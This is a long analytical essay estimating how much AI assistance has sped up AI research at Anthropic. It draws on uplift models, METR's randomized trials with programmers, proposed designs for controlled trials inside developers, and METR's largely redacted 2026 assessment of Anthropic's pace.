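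Kwa also tried the CES function with coding and other research work as the two inputs, and the uplift barely changes. If the two substitute poorly, with an elasticity of 0.5, the uplift is 2.75. Coding must then have become 23 times as fast, because researchers would now spend only 17% of their time on it. If they substitute well, with an elasticity of 2, the uplift is 2.91. Coding then need only be 4.8 times as fast, because researchers would now spend 83% of their time on it. Kwa explains that this stability is partly luck, because the eightfold increase in code happens to be close to e², and that the uplift would be less stable for other increases.

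The value of the code matters more. If AI speeds up unimportant code much more than important code, the uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. An earlier METR trial suggested, very imprecisely, that developers write about 1.8 times as many lines when they use AI. If that were true at Anthropic, the real increase in code would be about 4.4-fold, and the uplift would be roughly 1.8 to 2.1. But these figures assume that AI helps only with code. If it also makes other work 1.3 times as fast, the uplift rises from 2.83 to 3.22. Kwa's central estimate of the uplift from coding agents alone is about 2.5, and Kwa considers an uplift below 2 possible but unlikely.

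That conclusion depends more on β than on the choice of equation. If researchers spent only 30% of their time coding before AI, eight times the code would give an uplift of less than 1.9, even without discounting for wordier code. Kwa acknowledges substantial uncertainty about β, which Anthropic could reduce by asking its researchers how they spent their time before AI.

Cotra worked backwards from doubled progress and calculated an uplift of perhaps 10 by late 2026. Cotra compares this to a time warp in which researchers live through ten days for every day that passes outside. Informal reports from Anthropic staff put the uplift at about 12.

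The table compares these and other figures under the same assumptions: equal weights, the growth rates from the start of this section, and experiment compute that stays on its old trend. It ignores the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

| Researcher uplift | Where the figure comes from | Pace of efficiency gains | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | Greenblatt's guess, spring 2026 | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
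| 2.5 | Kwa's central estimate, second quarter of 2026 | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| 4 | Anthropic's staff poll, March 2026 | 2.0 times | 1.6 times |
| 10 | Cotra's inference, autumn 2026 | 3.2 times | 2.2 times |
| 12 | Informal staff reports, autumn 2026 | 3.5 times | 2.4 times |

Timing explains part of the gap between Kwa and Cotra. Anthropic's code per person was 2.5 times its baseline at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second, so it had probably risen further by October. Kwa's estimate also covers only the help from coding agents. But it is hard to explain the whole gap. With eight times the code, an uplift of 7.7 would require all other research work to be 7.4 times as fast. If code output had doubled again by October, other work would still have to be 3.7 times as fast, which is a lot for tasks such as choosing what to test.

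Working backwards also magnifies errors. If overall progress were only 1.4 times as fast, the same steps would give an uplift of 2.9, close to what Kwa inferred from code. An analyst who can't tell whether progress is 1.4 or 2 times as fast should therefore be very unsure about the uplift.

Staff may be overstating their uplift, so their reported figure of 12 does not confirm Cotra's 10. When the March poll gave a median of 4, Greenblatt guessed 1.55 and thought that well-informed employees who had considered the question carefully would say something nearer 1.5 than 4. If staff overstated their uplift by the same proportion in the autumn, a reported 12 would correspond to an actual uplift of a little under 5.

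Greenblatt's response to the poll is a useful test for similar claims. If the fourfold uplift had been real, Greenblatt would have shortened the median forecast for full automation of coding from four years to about 1.3 years. Anthropic thought that a doubling of overall progress was still far off, so either it was much more pessimistic about how much labour speeds up progress, or its poll measured something other than that uplift.

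Kwa calculates that an uplift of about 3.5 would double the speed of research and development, while Greenblatt calculates that doubling AI progress would take an uplift of 5.3. They use the same exponents, but their thresholds differ because Kwa counts only the output of research, while Greenblatt also counts the contribution from larger training runs.

### A sceptical estimate

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) asks whether AI that improves AI research could set off runaway progress. He calculates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. Naam argues that progress has shown no sign of accelerating although developers have put in exponentially more resources, and that they may need better AI just to maintain the pace.

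By a rough calculation, feedback this weak would let AI speed up progress by 11% to 25% in the long run, far less than a doubling. If each unit of progress improves the research tools enough to produce another 0.1 to 0.2 units, and those gains produce smaller gains of their own, the total comes to between 1.11 and 1.25 units.

Naam's claim that nothing has accelerated, made in September 2026, is harder to defend now that METR has published its estimate for Anthropic. Naam's point about resources is stronger, because if ideas were getting harder to find, one would expect inputs that multiply every year to produce only a straight line on a benchmark chart. METR's estimate doesn't refute Naam's main conclusion either, because AI can make research much faster for a while without sustaining the acceleration.

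### Training compute and experiment compute

The best public evidence that Anthropic has not simply trained bigger models comes from Kaplan, who wrote in December that algorithmic progress had driven most of the recent growth in model capabilities. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said that many of its 2026 models used far fewer than 10^26 operations, according to 机器之心. Kaplan also thought a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in a single run, as its research became more productive.

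These statements are of limited help because the growth rate of training runs cannot be determined from a ceiling on their size. A company whose training runs grew from 10^25 to 9 × 10^25 operations would have stayed under the ceiling despite a ninefold increase. "Dominated" is also vague, and the required uplift depends on the exact share. If efficiency supplied 80% of past progress instead of 56%, it would have to speed up only 2.25-fold to double the overall rate, and the required uplift would fall from 7.7 to about 5.

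More importantly, Kaplan's figures cover the compute used in one training run, while the input to the production function is the compute used for research. Denain and Wu describe the final run as the last step in a long process, in which companies also pay for experiments at several scales, synthetic data and unreleased models. Kaplan agrees that compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Algorithmic progress can therefore dominate even if much of it comes from buying more chips for experiments.

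Tadepalli builds on this to challenge METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration. If the company expands experiment compute in proportion to researcher uplift, then under Greenblatt's exponents, labour contributes 55% of the combined effect and compute 45%. AI's share of the whole acceleration would then fall from 80% to 44%.

AI's share of the combined effect depends on how much the developer can expand its experiment compute. Suppose researcher uplift is 4. If compute has also reached four times its old trend, AI accounts for 55% of the combined effect on a logarithmic scale. If compute has reached only 1.5 times its trend, AI accounts for 81%. Chips are scarce, and a developer that wants more for research has to buy them or take them from customers and training runs, so expecting compute to increase as much as researcher uplift seems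 optimistic. But even a smaller increase would matter, and only the developer knows how large it was.

When two causes multiply each other, the credit can also be divided in more than one way. When uplift and experiment compute are both 4, efficiency gains come four times as fast. AI alone would have made them 2.1 times as fast, and compute alone 1.9 times. AI accounts for 38% of the increase from 1 to 4 if it is added first and 71% if it is added last. Both figures are valid. Someone deciding whether to restrict research chips needs to know what AI could do without them. Someone asking whether the acceleration would have happened without AI should probably give AI some credit for chips that the company bought only because its researchers had become so productive.

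Some of the money for chips is unrelated to AI's help in research. Todd reports that the combined revenue of frontier developers, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized rate of eightfold in early 2026, with Anthropic growing about tenfold a year. More revenue pays for more compute and staff, so a model that sells well could speed up its developer's research even if no researcher used it.

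### The data that would settle more of this

A developer could separate the effect of AI assistance from those of compute and staff much better than outsiders can, using records it almost certainly has. It would need its monthly compute for experiments, separate from final training runs and customer use, and its research headcount by role. It would also need to know when each team began using each new model, and its own compute multipliers from before and after those dates. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to publish how it divides its compute, which would supply part of the data on experiment compute.

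With these records, the developer could remove the effects of the causes it can measure. Suppose efficiency gains come 2.8 times as fast, experiment compute is at 1.5 times its old trend, and extra staff multiply labour by 1.2. With equal weights, the remaining uplift is 7.7/(1.5 × 1.2), or about 4.3. This residual includes AI assistance and every cause that the developer did not measure.

A new training method is the most troublesome of these. If researchers discovered one without AI help, and it made efficiency gains 1.3 times as fast for a year, the uplift in this example would fall from 4.3 to about 2.5. The developer would have to ask who proposed and tested each important advance, and whether they could have done so without AI. It would have to ask the same questions about better data. Patel and Han report Greenblatt's point that automated researchers could have found many past improvements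 to pretraining data just by training on different versions and comparing the results. The gain counts as AI assistance if agents improved the data this way, but not if the company bought the same data from a supplier.

Adoption dates help separate AI assistance from causes that arrived at other times. If AI assistance is responsible, compute multipliers should begin to improve faster a few months after researchers get a better model, and improve most in the teams that use it most. A speedup that began before the model was available must have another cause. Differences between teams are weaker evidence than they seem, though, because teams that adopt AI early may also have the most chips or the most promising problems.

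The dates can also mislead when one change improves both the model and the research. A larger training run or a new reinforcement learning method can both raise a model's benchmark scores and make it a much better coding assistant. Code output and capability then rise together, although the extra code did not help produce the model. Mythos Preview may be an example. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of its release, considers a scaled-up training run a likely factor in the jump, and Anthropic's code output per person more than doubled in the quarter when staff began to use the model.

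## Controlled comparisons inside a developer

A developer could avoid much of this indirect inference by running an experiment. It would randomly assign some research to use AI assistance and other research to do without it during the same months. Both groups could draw on the same chips, colleagues and recent discoveries, so growth in compute or staff could not explain a difference between them.

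Suppose a typical project took 20 days last year and takes 10 days now that researchers use AI. If similar projects without AI take 14 days now, AI accounts for a factor of 1.4 in the twofold speedup, and everything else accounts for a factor of about 1.43. Nobody could separate the two factors without the 14-day figure.

The experiment measures what AI adds at the present level of compute, so it leaves out the effect of any chips the company bought because AI had made its researchers more productive.

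The control group also has to suit the claim. METR's baseline for Anthropic runs from March 2024 to October 2025, when researchers already had some help from AI. To check a claim of acceleration since then, a developer should compare its current assistant with the one its staff had in that period. Comparing it with no AI would measure the total speedup from AI, which will usually be larger.

### What a developer can vary

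The simplest approach is to randomize tasks. Researchers list the work they plan to do, and a coin flip determines whether they may use AI for each item. The developer then compares how long tasks took when AI was allowed and when it wasn't. Everyone works under both conditions, so differences in skill largely cancel out. This design assumes that people list the same work they would otherwise have done, and that using AI on one task does not speed up the next. It also misses any benefit from choosing different work when AI is available, because researchers list their tasks before the coin flips.

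A developer can include that benefit by giving some people or teams no AI, or only an older model, for perhaps three months and comparing everything they produce with everything the other group produces. The groups have to be alike at the start, which is hard to ensure with only ten or twenty teams. METR has considered randomizing by person for its own studies. It expects this to reduce the problem of people choosing convenient tasks. But it also expects that recruiting people willing to go without AI would be harder and that the study would detect effects less reliably.

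A team can also serve as its own control if the developer randomly chooses the periods in which it has a tool, then compares what it finishes with and without the tool. This comparison is biased if the team moves work between periods. If a team would finish ten projects in any month but puts off three until the tool comes back, it will finish seven without the tool and thirteen with it. The tool will seem to make research almost 1.9 times as fast even if it has no effect. Longer periods reduce this problem. METR has suggested taking away survey respondents' AI access for a month with some probability, though it proposed this to make people answer seriously when asked what the access is worth to them.

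The release of a new internal model allows a less disruptive comparison, because every team eventually gets the model. The company gives it to a few teams every two weeks, in random order, and at each point compares the teams that have it with those still waiting. The order has to be random, since the most eager teams would otherwise go first, and teams must not postpone work while they wait. The comparison ends after a couple of months, which is too soon to measure the effect on large projects. It also measures only the gain over the previous model. If four successive releases each made researchers 1.3 times as fast, together they would make them about 2.9 times as fast, provided that the gains multiply and the work stays similar.

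Finally, a developer can repeat a finished project. It restores the code, data and chip budget from the day the project began, and has people or agents redo the work with an older or newer model. It then measures how long they take to reach the original result, or how far they get in a fixed time. Neither the people nor the model can know the answer beforehand, which is a problem if the company trains on its own code and documents. The developer should also pick projects at random, including failures, because famous successes would show only how quickly AI can find ideas that worked. Even then, the comparison leaves out choosing the question, which is a large part of research.

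METR's pilot with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 is the closest public example. METR randomly assigned participants to one of the two models and gave everyone the same task of making a fine-tuning script (a program that trains an existing model further) run faster. The pilot used a single task with an easily measured goal, so the newer model's 1.8-fold speed-up may not apply to research in general. Chan and colleagues recommend similar tests that compare people working alone, AI working alone, and people working with AI. They warn that skilled participants are expensive and that results from different years are hard to compare because the participants differ.

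### METR's trials with programmers

METR's best-documented trials randomized tasks. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who maintain open-source software. On average, they had worked for five years on projects with more than a million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour.

Each programmer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. After the forecasts, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, but were free to use other tools or none. They recorded their screens and reported how long they spent on each task, including the time spent on changes that reviewers asked for.

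The programmers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and experts in economics and machine learning had forecast a cut of nearly 40%. Instead, the tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). After the trial, the programmers still believed that AI had cut the time by 20%. They were wrong about their own work by about 40 percentage points, even after weeks of using the tools, which is a good reason to prefer experiments to staff polls.

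The programmers defined their tasks before the coin flip, which mattered because they wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work when they could use AI. A study that counted lines would have found a large gain. Some earlier field studies counted lines or submitted changes, and found increases of 14% to 51%.

Although the forecasts were wrong about AI's effect, Becker and colleagues used them to correct for a chance difference in task difficulty. The tasks assigned to the AI condition were slightly harder, and a simple comparison of average times would have given a slowdown of 34%.

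They also looked into 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the programmers' deep knowledge of their projects, the projects' size, and the AI's unreliability (the programmers accepted less than 44% of its suggestions). Researchers at an AI company also know their code well, but they write many small programs for single experiments, and Becker and colleagues thought AI might help considerably more with small, new projects. Models have also improved a lot since then, so the trial's method is now more useful than its result.

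METR started another trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) published the estimates in February:

| Participants | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025: 16 programmers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025: 10 of the same programmers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025: 47 new programmers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

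Both of the later intervals include zero effect. But METR was more worried about bias, because the programmers had come to dislike working without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had held back some tasks in case the coin flip assigned them to work without it. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it.

For example, suppose AI cuts half of all ten-hour tasks to nine hours and the other half to two hours, saving 45% of the time overall. If programmers submit only the tasks that AI barely helps with, the trial will show a saving of just 10%.

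Some programmers refused to take part, and METR probably made this worse by cutting the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Others dropped tasks after the coin flip, and one completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Time had also become harder to record, because programmers running several agents worked on other things while they waited. METR concluded that by early 2026 AI was probably speeding programmers up, but that its data were only very weak evidence of how much.

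An outside reanalysis fits this explanation. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found a speed-up of 6% over the whole sample and 12% on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If the tasks people held back were mostly of this kind, the average would be too low. The highest estimate for any one programmer was 25%, but the highest of dozens of noisy estimates is probably partly due to luck.

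### How many projects a trial needs

METR's tasks took a couple of hours, but research projects take days or months and vary widely in length. Analysts usually compare the logarithms of the times, so a given speed-up factor counts the same for short and long projects. If the natural logarithm of project time has a standard deviation of 0.8, about two thirds of projects take between 0.45 and 2.2 times as long as a typical one.

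Suppose the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a speed-up by a factor s, using the usual 5% threshold for ruling out chance. With σ as the standard deviation, each group needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / (ln s)²

projects. For σ = 0.8 and s = 1.5, this is 2 × 7.84 × 0.64 / 0.164, or just over 61, so the developer needs 62 projects per group. For a twofold speed-up it needs only 21, and for a 1.2-fold speed-up about 300.

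A trial can detect an effect without measuring it precisely. If the trial with 62 projects per group finds a speed-up of exactly 1.5, the 95% interval runs from about 1.1 to 2.0. The developer would know that AI helps, but the true effect could be anywhere from a small gain to a doubling.

Forecasts of how long each project will take can reduce the number of projects needed. In METR's first trial, forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with actual times. Adjusting for equally good forecasts of log project time would remove 36% of the variance and reduce the number of projects needed per group from 62 to 40.

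Randomizing by team increases the number of projects needed, because projects from the same team resemble each other. If each team completes eight projects and the correlation between projects within a team is 0.2, the number needed rises by a factor of 1 + 7 × 0.2, or 2.4. Each group then needs about 147 projects from 19 teams, and few developers have 38 research teams that do comparable work.

But even a small trial could check the largest claims. With equal weights for labour and compute, AI would have to make researchers almost eight times as fast to double overall progress on its own. If a trial with only ten projects per group found a speed-up of 7.7, the interval would run from roughly 3.6 to 16. That estimate would be imprecise, but the trial could easily distinguish an eightfold speed-up from one of 1.5.

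### Problems specific to AI developers

A randomized trial normally assumes that giving AI to one group does not affect the other. Statisticians call such an effect interference. It is hard to avoid inside an AI developer because the groups share chips and code.

Imagine two equal groups that share enough chips to run 100 experiments a week. Before the trial, each group completes 50. Then one group gets AI and submits 150 a week, while the other still submits 50. If the chips run experiments in the order they arrive, the AI group completes 75 a week and the other group 25. Comparing the groups suggests that AI tripled the pace of research, but the company still completes 100 experiments a week, and would do so if everyone had AI.

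The developer can prevent this by giving each group its own chips. The comparison is then fair, but it may understate what AI could do if the developer moved chips to whoever could use them best.

Shared code usually biases the result the other way. If the group with AI fixes a bug or writes a useful tool, the group without AI benefits too. Suppose AI makes its users twice as fast and their improvements to shared code make the other group 1.3 times as fast. The trial will then find a speed-up of only about 1.5. A developer can start both groups from the same copy of the code and keep their changes apart until the trial ends, but merging the changes afterwards takes work.

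Companies in a race are also reluctant to run holdouts. METR notes that trials may become more expensive as AI improves, because the extra effort of doing a task without AI grows. In its survey of technical workers, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, but it suggests that a company might have to pay people a lot to work without AI.

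Still, the company's overall progress would slow only slightly. Suppose AI doubles researchers' output and the company holds out 5% of them for three months. Total research labour falls by 2.5%, and with equal weights for labour and compute, efficiency gains slow by about 1.3%. The company would lose roughly one day of progress over the three months, or about two days if AI made researchers ten times as fast. The delay could be longer if the held-out researchers were working on something that everyone else was waiting for, so the company should not choose them from such a team.

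A more serious difficulty is that few projects produce anything the developer adopts. If 5% of projects without AI lead to an adopted change, a group of 62 projects will produce about three. To detect a rise to 7.5%, the developer would need nearly 1,500 projects per group. Adopted changes also vary in how much compute they save, so comparing total savings would take even more projects. Most trials will therefore have to measure how long projects take to reach a settled result, and a developer will need further assumptions to turn that into a rate of algorithmic progress.

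The choice of tasks can distort the measured speed-up. If researchers list tasks they would never do by hand, such as Kwa's example of redoing a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check, a trial may record a 20-fold speed-up on work that hardly matters. If they list only tasks they would have done without AI, the trial will miss valuable work that AI has made possible. A developer can ask researchers to rate each task's importance before the coin flip, and then report the speed-up on important tasks separately.

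### What developers have published

No AI developer appears to have published a controlled comparison of its own research with and without AI. The closest example is *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024), a randomized trial with engineers at Google that found a speed-up of 21% on a coding task. The trial predates coding agents, and it covered only one assigned engineering task, so it cannot show whether research as a whole went faster.

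A developer may have run such a comparison privately. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what Anthropic shared for the 2026 assessment. It includes training metrics, benchmark scores, staff interviews and "AI speedup analyses". The list does not name a controlled experiment, but the speedup analyses could include one that Anthropic redacted from METR's report. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied on other non-public evidence for its February 2026 risk report, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. Neither compares researchers with AI to researchers without it.

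The lack of published trials is a little surprising, since a company that restricts a new model to some teams at first could run a trial just by choosing those teams at random and keeping records. Perhaps companies see no reason to slow anyone down to measure a speedup they think is obvious, but the programmers in METR's trial also thought AI had sped them up, when it had made them slower.

### A trial that could work

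A practical trial would give both groups AI. The control group would use the assistant that staff had in the baseline period, and the other group would use the best current one. This is the right comparison for a claim of acceleration, and researchers would probably object to it less than to working without AI.

The developer would take the next 80 research projects of roughly similar size instead of asking people to volunteer them, so that nobody could hold back the projects that AI helps with most. Researchers would first forecast how long each project should take and rate its importance, and the developer would then randomly assign 40 projects to each assistant. Every project would start from the same copy of the shared code and have its own reserved chips. Researchers would work on one trial project at a time, because METR found it hard to record time otherwise. Reviewers who did not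 know which assistant the researchers had used would decide when each project's result settled its research question.

Suppose the projects take ten working days with the current assistant and fifteen with the old one. The extra costs might be:

| Cost | Researcher-days |
|---|---|
| Slower work on 40 projects | 200 |
| Reviewing 80 results, one day each | 80 |
| Two people running the trial for six months | 220 |
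| Total | 500 |

That is about 2.3 years of one researcher's time, or $2.3 million if a researcher costs the company $1 million a year. Reserved chips would sometimes sit idle, which would add $120,000 if each project reserved 2,000 chip-hours at $3 an hour and left a quarter of them unused. These figures are invented, and projects that need large training runs would cost far more. But even several times the total would be small for a company that spends billions of dollars on compute.

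With forecasts as good as those in METR's trial, 80 projects would be enough to detect a 1.5-fold speed-up, though the interval would again be wide, from about 1.1 to 2.0. Three such trials with the same effect would narrow it to about 1.3 to 1.8, so it would make sense to run one after each major improvement in the company's models. The developer could also follow the adopted ideas and measure their compute multipliers, but collecting enough for a reliable comparison would take years.

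This trial would miss benefits that spread through the whole company, such as better shared tools, and any gain from using several agents on many projects at once. Randomizing the order in which teams get each new model would capture some of these effects with little extra effort. An outside evaluator could check the random draw and the records, and the company could publish the measured speed-up and its uncertainty interval without revealing what the projects were about.

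## METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026, is the fullest outside check of a developer's pace so far. METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's records and interviewing its staff, but did not run a trial. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason.

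### Access and redactions

METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's news summary *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

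*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR got more access than it expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given the chance, so it had to rely on scores from Anthropic. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

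METR controlled its methods and conclusions, and Anthropic could redact anything not already public. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The estimates of algorithmic progress are probably the greatest loss, because they would measure research results more directly than a benchmark score can.

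Anthropic said it redacted the details because they could help other developers speed up. METR reported this reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. METR also noted that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies, which gives any evaluator in this position some reason to soften its criticism.

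The redacted evidence may not be decisive, though. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure what it meant.

### How fast Anthropic was improving its models

The part of the assessment that outsiders can follow best uses the AECI, Anthropic's combined benchmark score. METR compared its rise since October 2025 with its rise from March 2024 to October 2025:

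| Analysis | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other assumptions about the difficulty of tasks | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

Anthropic progressed 1.9 times as fast as before. dprkay puts the recent trend at about 29 points a year, which would make the earlier trend about 15. In April, Anthropic had calculated nearly the same slope for the earlier period.

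The 95% interval understates the total uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or the assumption about the tasks' relative difficulty.

That last assumption can change the result a lot. Suppose three models, released a year apart, solve the easiest 55, 75 and 95 of 100 tasks. If the tasks are evenly spaced in difficulty, the two yearly gains are equal and progress has not accelerated. But if the difficulties follow a bell curve, the few very hard tasks are further apart in difficulty, and the second gain is about 1.8 times the first. METR found that most of the alternatives it tried fit the data about equally well, so it is impossible to tell from the scores alone whether the true factor is nearer 1.1 or 2.9.

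METR gives two possible explanations for why its estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. If the second explanation is right, 1.9 is presumably the better estimate of Anthropic's own rate of progress.

The first reading doesn't require a large error. Suppose scores rose 15 points a year for 19 months under the old trend and 29 points a year for 12 months under the new one. If the scores around October 2025, where the two trends meet, were about four points too low, correcting them would raise the old rate and lower the new one, and the ratio of new to old would fall to 1.4. Four points is about the size of the upper error bar on a single recent model's score, though an error that affected several models at once would be less likely.

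The earlier period may also have been unusually slow for Anthropic. If its normal pace was 18 points a year, 29 points would be an acceleration by a factor of 1.6 rather than 1.9. METR lists this among the reasons its estimate could be too high. It also warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

The newer unreleased models continued to score above the path that a single jump at Mythos would predict, which makes a lasting change more plausible. The public models alone would also fit a single jump, as Mowshowitz concedes.

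METR needed another way to date models that Anthropic never released, and it could use the day a model became available to most Anthropic employees. Mixing these dates with public release dates would cause errors. Suppose employees got two models six months apart and the second scored 14 points higher, a pace of 28 points a year. If an analyst dated the first model by its public release, two months after employees got it, but dated the second by employee access, the gap would shrink to four months and the pace would seem to be 42 points a year.

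Most of METR's team agreed on an overall factor of about 2. The published benchmark results alone might reasonably support a lower factor, perhaps 1.6 or 1.7, so the judgement seems to depend partly on the redacted evidence.

One piece of supporting evidence did become public. In August, Anthropic's public risk report put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. According to Brinsa, the confidential version gave a central estimate only slightly under 2, and METR calculated from that version's figures that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold speed-up. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the assessment, says it is plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

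METR's finding is also limited to well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and gradable results. METR is unsure how much of the gain carries over to open-ended work. Some news coverage suggested a broader finding, such as AP (2026), which reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It is much more confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. If the overall pace has doubled, an 80% share would mean that AI alone made progress about 1.7 or 1.8 times as fast, depending on how one divides the credit.

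Outsiders can check these claims to very different degrees:

| METR's claim | Evidence that outsiders can see | Evidence they cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| The pace has about doubled | AECI scores, including those of unreleased models; public benchmark scores | Key intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress |
| Faster growth in training compute is not the cause | Kaplan's statement that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used under 10^26 operations | The compute used for each model |
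| AI accounts for perhaps 80% | Interview quotations and informal staff polls | METR's main reasons for this figure |
| Nothing obvious will stop further acceleration over the next year | METR's statement that it found no such obstacle | The analysis of bottlenecks and the forecasts |

The third claim is the hardest to assess. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted version, says Anthropic redacted the reasons for crediting AI. In the interviews, one researcher said that colleagues used to skip some experiments because coding up an idea took a day or two, and that they now test many more ideas. AI could plausibly speed up research this way, but this account doesn't show how many of the extra ideas worked.

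Other staff gave different explanations. By dprkay's count, the assessment quotes 11 researchers, two of whom mentioned hiring. One considered it the biggest factor and the other considered it one of the two biggest. A third researcher favoured a non-AI factor that Anthropic redacted. The staff did not agree on how much AI contributed.

The researcher uplift of 12 that staff reported in October came from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji. METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

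METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the central parts of model training without people, although researchers described early signs that it might soon. If METR is right about the 80%, most of the effect must come from AI making people faster.

METR also thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large role when progress first sped up in late 2025. The two judgements are compatible only if AI took over from the earlier causes. Suppose progress ran at 1.9 times the old pace throughout the year. If AI supplied 30% of the extra 0.9 at first and 80% by October 2026, its contribution rose from 0.27 to 0.72, while the contribution of other causes fell from 0.63 to 0.18. This could happen if, for example, a new training method produced large gains that gradually ran out just as AI became more useful. But it would be a slightly odd coincidence for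 one to replace the other so smoothly.

The coincidence disappears if the pace was lower for much of 2026 and has risen since. dprkay guesses that progress was about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of the year and became twice as fast only recently. The AECI scores are too noisy to check this guess.

METR's confidence about training compute does not extend to the chips that researchers use for experiments. Even if METR is completely right about training runs, Tadepalli's objection that growth in experiment compute could reduce AI's share to less than half still applies.

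### Late-arriving reinforcement learning

nostalgebraist accepts that Anthropic's pace roughly doubled but doubts that AI assistance was the reason. The rival explanation, mentioned earlier, is that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning sped up OpenAI in 2024 and reached Anthropic about a year later.

The public ECI shows Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025 without including any internal models. Anthropic was improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either company sped up. It was again slightly faster after both had sped up, and it overtook OpenAI.

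Each company has sped up once, by a factor of about two. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration on top of the one from reasoning models, one might expect the frontier to be moving about four times as fast as it originally did.

nostalgebraist's explanation fits METR's own view that non-AI causes mattered in late 2025. It also fits the kind of progress that METR measured. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, and Epoch AI found the 2024 acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics. A late arrival of the same method at Anthropic would show up most clearly on well-specified tasks. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also attributes some of the recent speed-up to reinforcement learning making progress easier.

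The timing does not fit perfectly, however. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, well before its pace increased, so nostalgebraist's explanation requires Anthropic to have had the method for months before using it on a large enough scale. That is plausible, but to check it, outsiders would need figures like those METR saw on how much compute Anthropic used for reinforcement learning in each model.

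The sizes of the slopes also make it harder to attribute Anthropic's acceleration to reasoning models. Epoch AI estimates that the field's pace rose from about 8 to 15 ECI points a year, while Anthropic's rose from about 15 to 29 AECI points a year. If the points were equivalent, Anthropic would already have been improving as fast before its acceleration as the field did after adopting reasoning models, and it is not obvious why the same method would then double Anthropic's pace. But the two indexes use different tests, so this objection is only suggestive. Epoch AI also cites a smaller acceleration, of about 40% in October 2024, in METR's time horizon.

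OpenAI offers a better test, because a clear second rise in the slope of its benchmark scores would be hard to explain as the late arrival of a method that it introduced in 2024. If AI assistance now speeds up research greatly, OpenAI should be getting a second acceleration. The pretraining data that Cotra and Denain analysed with a colleague show loss falling much faster since early 2026. But OpenAI's earlier backlog of pretraining work may explain that, and growth in combined benchmark scores has sped up much less.

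METR considers late 2025 separately from October 2026, which partly answers nostalgebraist, because reinforcement learning could have started the acceleration and AI assistance could now be sustaining it. But the evidence that AI assistance is sustaining it is mostly redacted. On public evidence alone, nostalgebraist's explanation seems about as good as METR's for late 2025. For the most recent models, it seems somewhat worse only if the pace has continued to rise.

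### A jump as well as a steeper slope

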